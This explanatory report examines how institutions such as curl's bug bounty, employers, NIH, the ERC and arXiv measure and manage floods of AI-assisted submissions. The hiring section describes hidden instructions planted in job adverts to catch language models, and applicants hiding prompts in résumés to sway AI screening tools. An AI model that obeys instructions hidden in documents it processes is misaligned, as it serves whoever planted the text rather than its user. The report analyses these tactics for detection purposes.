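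curl received good and bad machine-written reports at the same time. In one week of December 2025, it received six reports, two of them clearly slop, while AI tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities then awaiting publication (Stenberg, *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*). A detector that judges each text individually could not have separated the good reports from the bad. According to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026), Google stopped accepting AI reports in March 2026. Under a similar rule, curl would have missed most of the year's confirmed flaws.

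The most serious curl flaw of 2026 also came from an AI-assisted search. A researcher at Anthropic found it with the company's new scanner for open-source software and reported it on 15 September. In rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours and shortened its release schedule to publish a fix, one of 22 in that version (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

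### Deciding what counts as valid

The yield depends heavily on what counts as "valid". In November, at the curl team's request, the same Anthropic scanner sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards and proposed a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. The yield was therefore 11% counting only vulnerabilities and 91% counting any real problem.

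The difference between those two figures would have mattered less in a 2025 batch, because fewer of the invalid reports described a real problem. In 2026, about 43% of curl's reports turned out to be ordinary bugs. A programme that records only "valid" and "invalid" would miss this change, so it is better to record at least three verdicts: vulnerability, ordinary bug and no real problem.

The standard for a valid report can also change. In autumn 2026 curl began to reject reports of vulnerabilities that were very unlikely to affect anyone, which it would previously have rated as minor. That change lowers the yield even if the reports stay the same. Duplicates cause a similar problem. People who point similar tools at the same code find the same flaws, and the second report of a real flaw is correct but adds almost nothing.

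### Other bounty programmes

Several programmes have reported a surge in submissions, but few publish the share that prove valid. Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, said its queues grew by more than 334% in three weeks. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* dates this to March 2026 and says most of the reports were false or low-quality. Reports to curl improved that same month, so there is no single trend across the field.

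Intigriti, another platform, has seen a sharp rise in first-time submitters since September 2025, and newcomers now send more submissions in their first 30 days than newcomers did a year earlier. Sophos, a security company, says its ratio of valid to invalid reports was always fairly low and that AI has made it much worse. About 420 researchers took part in 2025, and Sophos paid $59,400 for just over 52 reports, so at most about one researcher in eight earned anything.

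The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund run by HackerOne that had paid curl's rewards, paused new submissions on 27 March 2026. It had awarded over $1.5 million, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne (2026) attributed the pause to AI helping people find flaws faster than volunteers could fix them. The fund gave 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project. Slop is sometimes given as the reason for the pause, but it is unlikely to be the main one. The fund paid only for flaws that a project's maintainers had already confirmed, fixed and published, so invalid reports should rarely have qualified.

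### Reproducible proofs

Institutions can raise the share of valid reports among those that reach their experts by adding a check that takes the institution little effort. For security flaws, the usual check is a proof of concept, or reproducer, which is a script or small program that triggers the flaw. In *Scrutinize our assessments* and related posts, Stenberg asks for one that the team can build and run by itself. He also wants a person to write the opening paragraph, because someone who can't explain the flaw in a few sentences has not understood it.

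Suppose 100 reports arrive and five are valid. Four of the valid ones and five of the others come with a reproducer that works. If the team reviews those nine first, 44% of them are valid. At five minutes each, running all 100 reproducers takes about eight hours, while reviewing all 100 reports in full would take 150 to 1,200 hours at curl's pace. One valid report would wait at the back of the queue, which is a reason to delay reports without a working reproducer instead of deleting them.

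The team has to run the reproducer itself, in an isolated environment, because pasted output is not evidence, as the fake debugger session showed. curl already takes this approach with proposed code changes, which must pass about 200 automated checks before anyone spends time on them. Stenberg says junk has been much less of a problem among those proposals.

Reproducers are becoming less useful as a filter. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's work, but Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two. A reproducer also doesn't establish that the behavior it demonstrates is dangerous, so an expert still has to judge that. The scanner's 45 reports came with reproducers, but 40 of the reports were not vulnerabilities, often because the problem required a combination of settings that nobody would use.

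### Track records

Institutions can also easily check how many of a sender's past submissions proved valid. Node.js, a widely used platform for running JavaScript programs, began requiring people who report vulnerabilities to have a minimum "Signal", HackerOne's measure of a researcher's record. Node.js later paused its bounty for lack of funding. Bugcrowd moves researchers with good records through its queue faster and limits how many reports new researchers may send.

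Bugcrowd also reviews any account that sends ten invalid reports in a row. If each of a researcher's reports has a 15% chance of being valid, ten in a row will all be invalid 20% of the time. At 5%, the figure is 60%. So the rule will often flag honest researchers who are no worse than curl's average reporter used to be. This is tolerable because the first consequence is only a review, and Bugcrowd suspends an account only if it finds unchecked automated reports. A separate rule requires an identity check after ten invalid reports in total, which even a fairly good researcher will reach before long.

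The main weakness of track records is that newcomers have none. Most people who report flaws to curl have never done so before, and Rogers, who supplied more than 400 possible problems, was a stranger to the team. A programme that refused strangers would have lost those reports, so it is safer to use records to order the queue than to decide who may submit. Records also work only if people can't easily start again under a new name, which is why Bugcrowd ties them to identity. Bugcrowd adds that academics have suggested a similar idea, accepting papers only from email addresses linked to a known researcher or institution, but says this is not enough.

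### Invented references

Journals can't easily calculate a yield for whole papers, because referees disagree about quality and their verdicts take months. But they can check some parts, such as whether the works a paper cites exist, which is the closest equivalent of running a reproducer. A program extracts the title, authors, year and identifier of each reference, looks them up in databases of published work, and flags any reference that matches nothing or whose identifier leads to a different paper. An editor then searches for the flagged references by hand.

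*LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimated that one archive received thousands of non-existent references in a single month, so the problem seems large enough to make this worthwhile. A non-existent reference is also better evidence than a detector's score, because anyone can check whether the cited work exists, and the author can respond by producing it.

However, a checker can also fail to match genuine references, because databases leave out old books, theses and many works in smaller languages, and authors make typing errors. If a checker fails to find 2% of genuine references, a paper with 40 of them has a 55% chance of at least one false flag, so rejecting papers for a single unmatched reference would be unreasonable. Fewer than 1% of such papers would have four or more false flags. Even a threshold of four would be unfair to a historian who cites many archives, because the misses would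 be concentrated in papers like theirs. Journals should therefore set thresholds by field, or reject a paper only after its author has failed to produce the cited work.

The check also can't show whether a real paper supports the claim it is cited for. An author can run the same program before submitting, and passing would then mean only that someone had checked the citations, which many senders of slop don't do.

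### Where yield does not help

Yield is a late signal because staff must review submissions to measure it, and a flood brings more than they can review. They can save time by checking a random sample. If 10 of 200 sampled submissions are valid, the yield is about 5%, give or take three percentage points. But a security team can't ignore the rest, since one of the unread reports may describe a flaw that criminals are already using.

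Recent figures can mislead as well. If staff reject obvious nonsense in minutes but take weeks to confirm a real flaw, the share of valid reports among those closed so far will be lower than the share among all those that arrived this month. Staff should group reports by arrival date and wait until nearly all of a group have a verdict before calculating its valid share.

Yield means little for a regulator, because a comment such as "I oppose this rule because it will raise my heating bill" is neither valid nor invalid. An agency could count the share of comments that raise a new fact or legal point, but then thousands of sincere comments that only state a preference would look like a flood of junk. The agency can still check particular claims, such as whether a cited study exists.

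A low yield also does not show that submissions are coordinated. Stenberg thinks that many of curl's worst reporters believed they were helping, and nothing suggests that anyone organised them. Bugcrowd found three sources behind its surge: novices using AI agents, automated pipelines that sent bulk reports, and security firms that appeared to be using its reviewers to train their own AI systems. The firms sent thin reports from several accounts and used each verdict, including rejections, to learn what counts as a real flaw. All three groups had low yields, and Bugcrowd identified the firms by linking their accounts rather than by counting their invalid reports.

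## Measuring whether applications still tell candidates apart

An employer cannot track yield the way a security team does, because nobody knows whether applicants suit a job until they have done some of it. Employers rely on clues instead, and for a long time a cover letter tailored to the job was a useful one. They can test whether such letters still predict who is good at the work.

### Why a tailored letter was informative

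Economists call this kind of clue a signal. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory, a signal separates strong candidates from weak ones if it is harder for the weak ones to send. An electrician who has rewired thirty old houses can explain in half an hour why a rewiring job suits them, while someone who has never done it would need an evening of reading to write anything as specific.

Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them are suited to it. A tailored letter improves an applicant's chances, which is worth $15 to them, and everyone values their time at $20 an hour. A suited applicant needs half an hour to write the letter, which costs $10, so it is worth writing. An unsuited applicant needs two hours, which costs $40, so it isn't. People vary, so suppose 16 of the 20 suited applicants and 8 of the 80 unsuited ones write a letter. An employer who reads only those 24 letters finds 16 suited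 applicants.

If a chatbot cuts the effort to almost nothing, tailoring pays for everyone.

| Stage | Suited applicants who tailor | Unsuited applicants who tailor | Share of tailored letters from suited applicants | Correlation between tailoring and fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailoring takes effort | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 67% | 0.66 |
| Some applicants use chatbots | 18 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 31% | 0.32 |
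| Nearly all do | 18 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 20% | 0 |

At the last stage, the employer would do as well by choosing candidates at random, even if every letter is truthful and better written than before.

### Freelancer.com before and after chatbots

Two research teams have measured this change on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short online jobs with a price and a brief letter. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score letters from 0 to 18 on questions such as whether the writer had read the details of the job and avoided stock phrases. Letters copied almost unchanged from a worker's other applications got no credit for tailoring. They used the site's click records to measure how long each worker took to apply after opening an advert. Before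 ChatGPT, the average was a minute and a half.

Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on their applications wrote more tailored letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers seem to have understood this. A letter one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when the average winning bid was $113.

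By the spring of 2024 the same difference was worth only $15, and the letter's score no longer predicted a five-star rating. Letters written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT, and among them the applications done most quickly scored highest. The time a worker spent still predicted a good result almost as well as before, but employers could no longer infer that time from the letter.

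Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of that tool in April 2023. Their data cover 5.8 million applications for programming and marketing jobs, from three months before the launch to five months after it. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it. They measured tailoring by how much a letter's distinctive words overlapped with the advert's, and counted a callback whenever an employer opened a private chat with an applicant.

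After the tool launched, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the correlation with job offers disappeared. (Strictly, these are regression slopes that compare each worker's applications with one another and control for price and reputation.) Employers gave tailoring 70% less weight in letters written with the tool and 36% less in letters written without it. Some of the letters written without it may have come from other chatbots, but the result suggests that workers who still wrote every letter by hand also lost much of the benefit of tailoring. Employers who had hired on the site before cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, and new employers cut it by a little over a quarter.

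The tool's effect on the people who used it is less certain. The 51% rise in callbacks that Narayanan quotes comes from an earlier version of the paper. In the November 2026 version, the estimated gain is 3.2 percentage points, or 44%, from using the tool and 5.2% from having access to it. Cui and colleagues now call this evidence suggestive, because it assumes that workers with and without access would otherwise have followed the same trend, and small differences in trend would erase the effect. The fall in the value of tailoring doesn't depend on that comparison.

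*Labor market signals* (2026), a study accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics*, found that language models improved applicants' letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but found no gain in interview invitations. The improvements were mainly in the standard passages that recruiters care little about. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using such models placed more value on good letters written by people.

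### Who loses when letters stop working

Galdin and Silbert used a simulation to estimate how losing the information in cover letters would affect hiring. From data collected before ChatGPT, they inferred each worker's ability and the lowest price at which the job was worth doing. They then recalculated who would get each job if employers saw no letters, only prices, ratings and a few other facts. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

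Able workers lose partly because employers can't recognise them, and partly because they tend to charge more and so can't compete on price alone. In the simulation, wages fell by 5%, but employers were slightly better off because cheaper labour more than made up for worse matches. An employer could therefore lose the ability to tell candidates apart without being much worse off.

This simulation describes an extreme case in which letters reveal nothing, and it infers ability from workers' behavior instead of measuring it. Cui and colleagues found that wages and the shares of jobs filled and completed did not change in the months after the launch. The two results are compatible because the same number of people can be hired at the same pay even if different people are hired. An employer who watches only these measures would miss a change in who gets hired.

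Employers replaced the letters with work histories. The link between a worker's reputation score on the site and callbacks grew 22% stronger after the tool arrived. Reputation is a poor substitute by Galdin and Silbert's estimate, since the characteristics employers can see, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Relying on it also disadvantages workers who have yet to get a first job on the site.

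### A falling correlation as an alarm

An institution can run this test on its own applicants. Staff score a sample of letters for tailoring using a fixed set of questions, measure the same applicants' ability separately, for example with a supervised work test, and calculate the correlation between the two scores. If they repeat this every few months and the correlation drops, the letters have become less useful for choosing candidates.

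Like yield, the test doesn't need an AI detector, because it depends on what the letters predict, regardless of who or what wrote them. If every applicant used a chatbot but well-suited applicants still wrote better letters, the correlation would hold and the employer would have no reason to worry.

The sample must include applicants with poor letters. If staff test only people whose letters impressed them, the letters will barely differ in quality, and the correlation will look weak even when letters still distinguish stronger applicants from weaker ones. Galdin and Silbert's data on completed jobs have this limitation because they cover only hired workers.

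The sample size needed depends on how good the measure of ability is. Galdin and Silbert put the correlation between letters and ability at 0.55 before ChatGPT. With 50 randomly chosen applicants, an employer would typically measure a correlation of that size to within about 0.2, which is enough to tell it from zero. Callbacks are a much noisier measure. Tailoring explained only 0.03% of the variation in callbacks on Freelancer.com even before the tool arrived, so detecting the fall would take well over 100,000 letters from each period, which a platform has but a single employer doesn't.

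Callbacks also show what employers believe about letters, which may not match what the letters are worth. Other changes, such as a different kind of job or applicant, can lower the correlation too. Cui and colleagues found that the link between callbacks and the price a worker asked hardly changed over the same months, so employers had not simply become careless. Like a low yield, a falling correlation does not show whether applications were coordinated.

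### How many applications employers receive

Most figures for 2026 come from companies that sell hiring software or services for job seekers. *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026) quotes the recruiting software firm Ashby. *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (Past the Bots, 2026) cites a report by Workday, which sells personnel software. *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026) cites data from Simplify, an employment platform.

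| Source of the data | What it counts | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | Applications per hire | About 100 (early 2021) | About 291 |
| Workday | Median applicants per filled job | 58 (2025) | 69 (2026) |
| Simplify | Applications per job seeker per month | 22 (2024) | 45 (May 2025) |
| Freelancer.com | Applications per coding job | 29 (2021–22) | 63 (2022–24) |

All four rose, but it's hard to say how much of the increase is due to AI. If employers hired a third fewer people and nobody applied more often, applications per hire would still rise by half. Burleigh notes that US hiring is close to its lowest in ten years, excluding the pandemic. LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, says applications have risen 30% since before the pandemic, far less than the near-tripling Ashby reports.

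Freelancer.com's figures are the most useful because they come from the site's own records. The average worker in Galdin and Silbert's sample sent 12.8 applications in the 20 months after ChatGPT's release, up from 10.4 in the 23 months before. The number of workers applying rose faster, by 46%, and 84% of them had never been hired on the site, up from 71%. So the increase in applications came at least as much from new applicants as from busier ones, although some of the new accounts may belong to people who already had one.

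As applications increase, each one is less likely to succeed, which also gives people a reason to send more. On Freelancer.com, each application's chance of success fell to 45% of its former level, so a worker would have to send 2.2 times as many to expect the same number of jobs. Shapero says the many applicants that result "look pretty similar". But Galdin and Silbert's scores for the letters varied more after ChatGPT than before. Employers could still tell the letters apart, but the differences no longer helped them judge the applicants.

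### Mass applicants and invented candidates

Some of the volume comes from services that apply to jobs automatically. Breezy HR, another vendor of hiring software, classed 6% of applications for operations jobs (9,459 of 154,397) and 54% of those for repair jobs as coming from bots. These figures depend on what the company treats as a bot. Its category could easily include both a real mechanic who pays a service to apply to 200 garages and an invented one.

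The mechanic appears once in each garage's pool, always with the same name, telephone number and work history, so only a platform that serves many employers would notice the volume. Somebody running false identities, by contrast, often sends one employer several candidates with different names. Those candidates may share a device, a home address, a telephone number or a document template, and later perhaps a bank account for their wages. Staff can search for these overlaps in the same way that Bugcrowd linked the accounts of security firms. Housemates share addresses and clients of one CV-writing service share templates, so a single match should lead to a check, not a rejection.

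The Markup (2026), a news organisation that covers technology, described suspected fake candidates for one of its jobs. Their LinkedIn links were broken or led to profiles that were nearly empty or listed different employers from those on their résumés. When asked why they wanted the job, they gave almost the same four-sentence answer, summarising the organisation's "About" page and the advert in a fixed order.

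The Markup had not banned AI from applications, and honest applicants using the same chatbot can sound alike, so the similar answers alone would be weak evidence that the candidates were fake. The mismatched work histories are stronger evidence because using a chatbot to polish an honest application should not change where somebody worked. These clues suggest that the candidates were fake, but they don't show that one organiser invented them all.

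Staff can check a candidate's identity by asking to see an identity document on camera during the interview, phoning a former employer on a number they found themselves, and confirming that the person who starts work is the one they interviewed. They will also catch someone using a real person's name if they contact that person directly, as in identity sampling.

Vendors' surveys reveal little about how often this happens. Fortune (2025) cites a report by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, that 65% of US hiring managers have caught applicants using AI deceptively. That figure covers reading answers from a script, hiding text in a résumé and appearing as a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a face or voice. Reading from a script and using a deepfake are very different problems, so an employer can't use the combined figure to decide how much to spend on identity checks.

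### Instructions that only a machine would follow

Some employers hide an instruction in their job adverts for language models to follow, expecting human applicants to ignore it. Intrinsic, a security start-up, asked any language model to begin its answer with the word "BANANA", and caught one application this way, according to Slashdot's *Weed Out ChatGPT-Written Job Applications By Hiding a Prompt Just For AI*. *The Frog Poem Test*, by pickuma, describes a stronger version used by Parallel Distribution, a social media company. Its advert told any language model to email a poem about a frog to a special address, with the candidate's name as the subject, and the company received one.

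An answer that starts with "BANANA" shows only that somebody generated the text from the whole advert without reading the result. An emailed poem suggests that a program read the advert and could send messages by itself, unless a person sent it as a joke. Neither trap shows that the candidate is invented or unsuitable.

These are anecdotes, and neither company has reported how many automated applications its trap missed. To see why that rate matters, suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 100 use a fully automatic service and 600 paste the advert into a chatbot for help with their own letter. If the trap catches 30% of the first group and 5% of the second, it flags 30 from each, so half the flags fall on people who applied themselves. Hidden text can also confuse blind applicants, whose screen readers may read the instruction aloud. The trap is likely to catch fewer automated applications over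 time, because developers train models to ignore commands hidden in documents.

Applicants also hide instructions in résumés to influence screening software, and vendors' estimates of how many do so vary widely. Greenhouse reported that 41% of US job seekers admitted to the practice. The staffing company ManpowerGroup told The Independent that it found hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scanned with a new system, and guessed that the overall share was in the single digits. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, reports that researchers at Duke University and their partners found hidden instructions in at least 1% of 200,000 résumés on one hiring platform.

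Some of the gap arises because one figure counts applicants and the other counts résumés, and a person who has hidden text once may send most of their résumés without it. But if 41% of applicants hid text in even one résumé in ten, about 4% of résumés would contain it. The Duke figure is a minimum, so it doesn't rule out a share that high. It is still the better guide because the researchers examined documents instead of asking people about their habits. Software can find hidden text by comparing a file's contents with what appears on the page, and unlike a detector's score, the result is something an employer can show the applicant.

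### What employers changed and whom it affected

Most employers appear to have responded by adding human work. *Is That Applicant Real?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026) reports that more than half of the 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers Greenhouse surveyed in five countries had added an extra interview with a person. *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 89% of the survey's 500 respondents in the United Kingdom and Ireland believed they had turned away real candidates whose applications looked fake or AI-generated. This figure measures belief and doesn't count the people affected, but it suggests that employers are acting on suspicions they don't trust.

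An extra interview gives employers better information about the people they meet, but it can't help applicants who are never interviewed. Greenhouse's chief executive says only five applications in 100 lead to an interview. The company proposes having software interview every applicant, and it sells software that does this. In the same survey, 41% of employers already used such interviews, and 36% of those said they had found strong candidates they would otherwise have missed.

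The survey asked employers for their impressions and did not compare interview results with later performance, so it cannot show whether the interviews select better people. An AI interview restores some of the effort of applying, since each applicant must spend perhaps 15 minutes on it, but the effort is about the same for suited and unsuited people. The interview would help tell them apart only if the questions were harder for unsuited applicants, and some applicants already read out chatbot-written answers. Greenhouse's own surveys also differ on how willing people are to take AI interviews. Only 8% of job seekers in the United Kingdom and Ireland said they would refuse one, while Walker reports that 38% of US applicants said they had walked away from a job because of one.

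Freelancer.com limits how many applications each member can send. During the period Cui and colleagues studied, free members could send six a month, and the $8.95 plan that included the AI tool allowed 100, or about nine cents each. They think the limits may explain why the tool did not cause a large surge in applications. But the average job drew twice as many applicants after ChatGPT as before, and limits per member don't restrict how many members apply.

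The site could also use information that employers never see, such as the time each worker spends on an application. Cui and colleagues found that workers who spent about three more minutes editing the tool's draft were 0.29 percentage points more likely to get an offer, when the average chance was 0.44%. Workers may have spent longer on jobs that already suited them. In that case, editing time would be a useful signal even if the editing itself had no effect. It would stop being useful once workers learned to leave the page open before applying to inflate their recorded time.

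A supervised work test measures ability directly instead of relying on signals such as cover letters. Supervision matters because a chatbot can do an unsupervised test as easily as it writes a letter. The test still takes time from every applicant, including the many who won't get the job, so employers could give it late in the process or pay people to take it.

Recommendations can also replace the cover letter as evidence that a candidate fits, the economist Judd Kessler argues in Knowledge at Wharton. A chatbot can write the text, but a former manager who praises everybody will soon lose credibility, so managers still have a reason to be selective. However, recommendations and work histories both favour people who already have jobs and contacts. A school-leaver with neither used to be able to make up some of the difference by writing a good letter.

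Applicants may also be hearing less from employers. In a survey by Employment Hero, a software company, 44% of workers said an employer had stopped replying to them while they were looking for a job (Edmunds (2026), in *Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market*). The company partly blames the volume of applications, but it gives no figure from before chatbots for comparison, and employers ignored applicants long before 2022.

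## Counting submissions per person

Research funders, journals and preprint servers hear from the same people year after year, so they can count how many submissions each person sends, whereas most employers see each applicant only once. Counting requires no judgement about the text or what wrote it. Institutions can also use the counts to work out whether a cap on submissions per person in a given period would help.

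### Two ways for a pool to double

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 submissions a year from 800 people, of whom 600 send one and 200 send two. A few years later it receives 2,000 a year. The number of authors may have doubled, with each submitting at the old rate, or 20 of the authors who used to send one may now send 51 each while everyone else submits as before.

| | Before | Twice as many people | Twenty very busy people |
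|---|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Submissions | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share sent by the 20 most active | 4% | 2% | 51% |
| Submissions left under a cap of two | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,020 |

If a doubling in authors caused submissions to double, a cap of two per person removes nothing, because nobody exceeds it. If 20 people caused the growth, the same cap removes almost half the pool and affects one author in 40. Before announcing a cap, an institution can use its own records to count the submissions above the limit.

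A sudden burst of submissions from someone with no record is another warning sign. Staff can work out what share of newcomers sent six or more submissions in their first year, using records from before chatbots existed, and compare it with this year's share. Those records are a better baseline than a model in which people write at random, because real people vary far more. In such a model, with an average of one submission a year, about six people in 10,000 would send six or more in a year.

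In 2025, Carlos Chaccour and colleagues looked for such newcomers among people who write letters to the editor, which are short comments on published papers that need no new data but still count as publications. They analysed more than 730,000 letters published since 2005 and searched for people who had suddenly joined the most active 5% of letter writers. Nearly 8,000 did so between 2023 and 2025. These newcomers made up about 3% of active authors in those years but contributed to 22% of the letters, or nearly 23,000.

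That is only about three letters each, or somewhat more if several people signed the same letter. Three letters in three years is not suspicious by itself, so the finding is stronger for the group as a whole than for most of its members. The timing suggests that chatbots made the difference, but the number of authors on a letter cannot confirm it.

Counting by name can also split a person who sometimes signs with a middle initial into two, or merge different people who share a name. For example, two dozen researchers called Wei Zhang would look like one very prolific author.

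### Forty applications in one round

The best-known cap on grant applications was a response to a few extreme cases. NIH (2025) wrote in notice NOT-OD-25-132 that AI tools had enabled principal investigators, the scientists who lead projects, to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. NIH did not state how many investigators did this or how it knew that AI was responsible, and elsewhere in the notice it wrote only that some of the applications "may have been" generated with AI.

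Since its 25 September 2025 deadline, NIH has accepted at most six applications a year from each principal investigator. New proposals, renewals, resubmissions and revisions all count, and an application with several principal investigators counts toward each one's limit. Training grants and conference grants are exempt.

Under the notice, NIH also will not treat an application as the applicant's original idea if AI substantially developed it or any section of it. If NIH detects this after awarding a grant, it may disallow costs, suspend or end the grant, and refer the case to the government's research misconduct office. This rule is much harder to apply than the cap of six applications, which only requires counting. The notice doesn't define "substantially", and NIH plans to rely on detection software, which sometimes labels a text as machine-written when a chatbot only polished it.

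According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024, so the cap affected few people. If those applicants averaged nine applications each and everyone else averaged two, NIH would receive about 209 applications for every 100 applicants, and the cap would remove four of them, or 2%.

Any underlying growth would hide a cut of that size, and applications grew in 2026. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), a September notice, reports that 33,640 applications were reviewed for the May 2026 meetings of its advisory councils, which make the final recommendations on funding. That was a record, even though it was the first round under the cap. For the January 2027 round, NIH already had more than 35,000 applications before the small-business deadlines had passed.

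The quota's reset may have added to the latest total. Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026) reports, citing NIH, that the count starts again with applications due from 25 May 2026, which belong to the January 2027 round. Investigators who had reached the limit of six could therefore apply again. But if so few people reach the limit, the reset can explain only a small part of the increase.

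NIH has kept up with applications by discussing fewer of them. Its panels now discuss 30–35% in most meetings, down from about half, though each application still gets written critiques from three reviewers. NIH made this change to clear a backlog from the autumn 2025 government shutdown, but says it has kept the change because of the number of applications.

The notice doesn't mention the cap, and NIH does not appear to have published how many investigators reached it in 2026. The cap may well have ended the bursts of 40 applications, but it clearly did not reduce the total to what reviewers could handle in the usual way.

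### Rising totals at other funders

Funders other than NIH have also seen applications rise. Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, director of the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), collected figures from 12 funders, including the European Research Council, the Australian Research Council and the medical charity Wellcome. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that applications were on average 57% higher in 2025 than in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Applications for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships for early-career researchers rose by 142%.

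Rees and Wilsdon say that nobody can yet pinpoint whether or how AI use is linked to these changes, although they think recent studies make a link likely. Applications also rise for ordinary reasons, such as more researchers or cuts in other funding. The total number of applications doesn't show whether more people applied or the same people applied more often, which a funder needs to know before it sets a cap.

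The quality figures are weak evidence of AI use. The share of applications that fell below the threshold for further consideration dropped from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025. Chatbots would produce that pattern by improving weak proposals, though 2018 is well before ChatGPT. Rees and Wilsdon also warn of "convergence", in which proposals become more alike. This fits evidence from NSF and NIH proposals that heavier AI use goes with less distinctive projects. Wilsdon later reported in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* that early data for 2026 suggested even faster growth.

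The European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual scientists across Europe, did not need a cap like NIH's because it already had a stricter one. The University of South Bohemia's *ERC informuje o dulezitych zmenach v ramci pracovniho programu pro rok 2028* explains that an applicant may submit only one proposal under the 2027 programme. With this limit, the number of applications can grow only if more people apply or the same people reapply more often.

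The ERC tried to slow repeat applications. In a letter of 16 April 2026, its president, Maria Leptin, wrote that asking applicants to consider whether their ideas were ready had done little, and announced that each waiting period for unsuccessful applicants would become a year longer (ERC, 2026).

According to ResearchMar's *ERC Scientific Council readjusts rules for reapplication* (2026), the existing rules exclude an applicant who gets a B in the first stage of assessment from the next year's call, and one who gets a C, the lowest score, from the next two. Someone who always gets a B and reapplies as soon as possible therefore applies every second year. An extra year's wait would mean applying every third year, which cuts their applications by a third. For someone who always gets a C, the cut would be a quarter. This effect is much larger than NIH's cap could have, because the rule affects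 ordinary unsuccessful applicants and not just a prolific few.

The European Research Council's (ERC) stricter resubmission rules also affected enough people to cause a protest. More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter against the change, according to The Transmitter's *European Research Council backtracks on stricter grant resubmission rules*, and the ERC withdrew most of it on 29 April. Critics had said the plan would "discourage bold ideas", according to Times Higher Education's *ERC reverses rules for reapplications following researcher outcry* (2026). The old waiting periods remain for Starting, Consolidator and Advanced Grants, and only Synergy Grants, which fund small groups of investigators, get stricter ones.

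UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder in the United Kingdom, has concentrated on processing applications faster. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved. An application's chance of success therefore fell to about 28% of its former level, so a one-in-four chance would have become about one in 14. As on Freelancer.com, the falling odds give people a reason to apply more often.

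UKRI is releasing data on up to 2,000 proposals to test whether AI could reduce reviewers' work. In its July 2026 strategy, it promises to halve processing times by 2031, with a target of 90 days for proposals on subjects that researchers choose themselves. Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026) lists methods including reformed peer review, AI and "demand management", which generally means limiting the number of applications. Faster processing alone does not improve applicants' chances of funding.

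### Two papers a month

arXiv is a server where researchers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, post papers before journals have reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that each paper meets basic scholarly standards. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced that arXiv had received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, against 20,569 two years earlier. These led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five submissions.

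Since 1 October, arXiv has allowed each person to submit at most two new papers per calendar month. It also limits papers awaiting a decision to three at once, a rule it has applied since 2024. Previously, moderators decided individually whom to slow down, because only a few people wrote faster than seemed humanly possible. Boboris calls the new limit a stopgap while arXiv works out a reasonable pace for authors who use AI and improves its moderation tools.

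arXiv had evidence that the problem was concentrated. Gault (2026) quotes a statement by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, that a relatively small proportion of authors submitted many low-quality papers and took up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Other authors' papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

闻乐 (2026) explains on the Chinese news site ifeng that a rejected paper still uses one of a submitter's two monthly places on arXiv, because a moderator had to look at it. A paper that its submitter deletes before arXiv announces it does not count. The limit covers all subjects together, even though submissions in the AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years while other categories had roughly doubled.

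In October the total rose anyway, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This is an increase of 4.4%, or about 1% in the daily average, since October is a day longer than September. The total could have risen without anyone breaking the rule, because the cap doesn't limit the number of people who submit. If each person had made two submissions, 21,076 people would have been enough to produce the October total, and arXiv has far more potential authors than that.

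Whether the cap reduced the total depends on how many submissions would have arrived without it. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports that submissions first passed 30,000 in March 2026, so they grew by an average of at most 5% a month from then to September. Another month of 5% growth would have brought about 42,400 submissions, only some 200 more than actually arrived. If submissions would otherwise have grown 10% in October, perhaps because the academic year had started, the cap prevented or postponed about 2,200.

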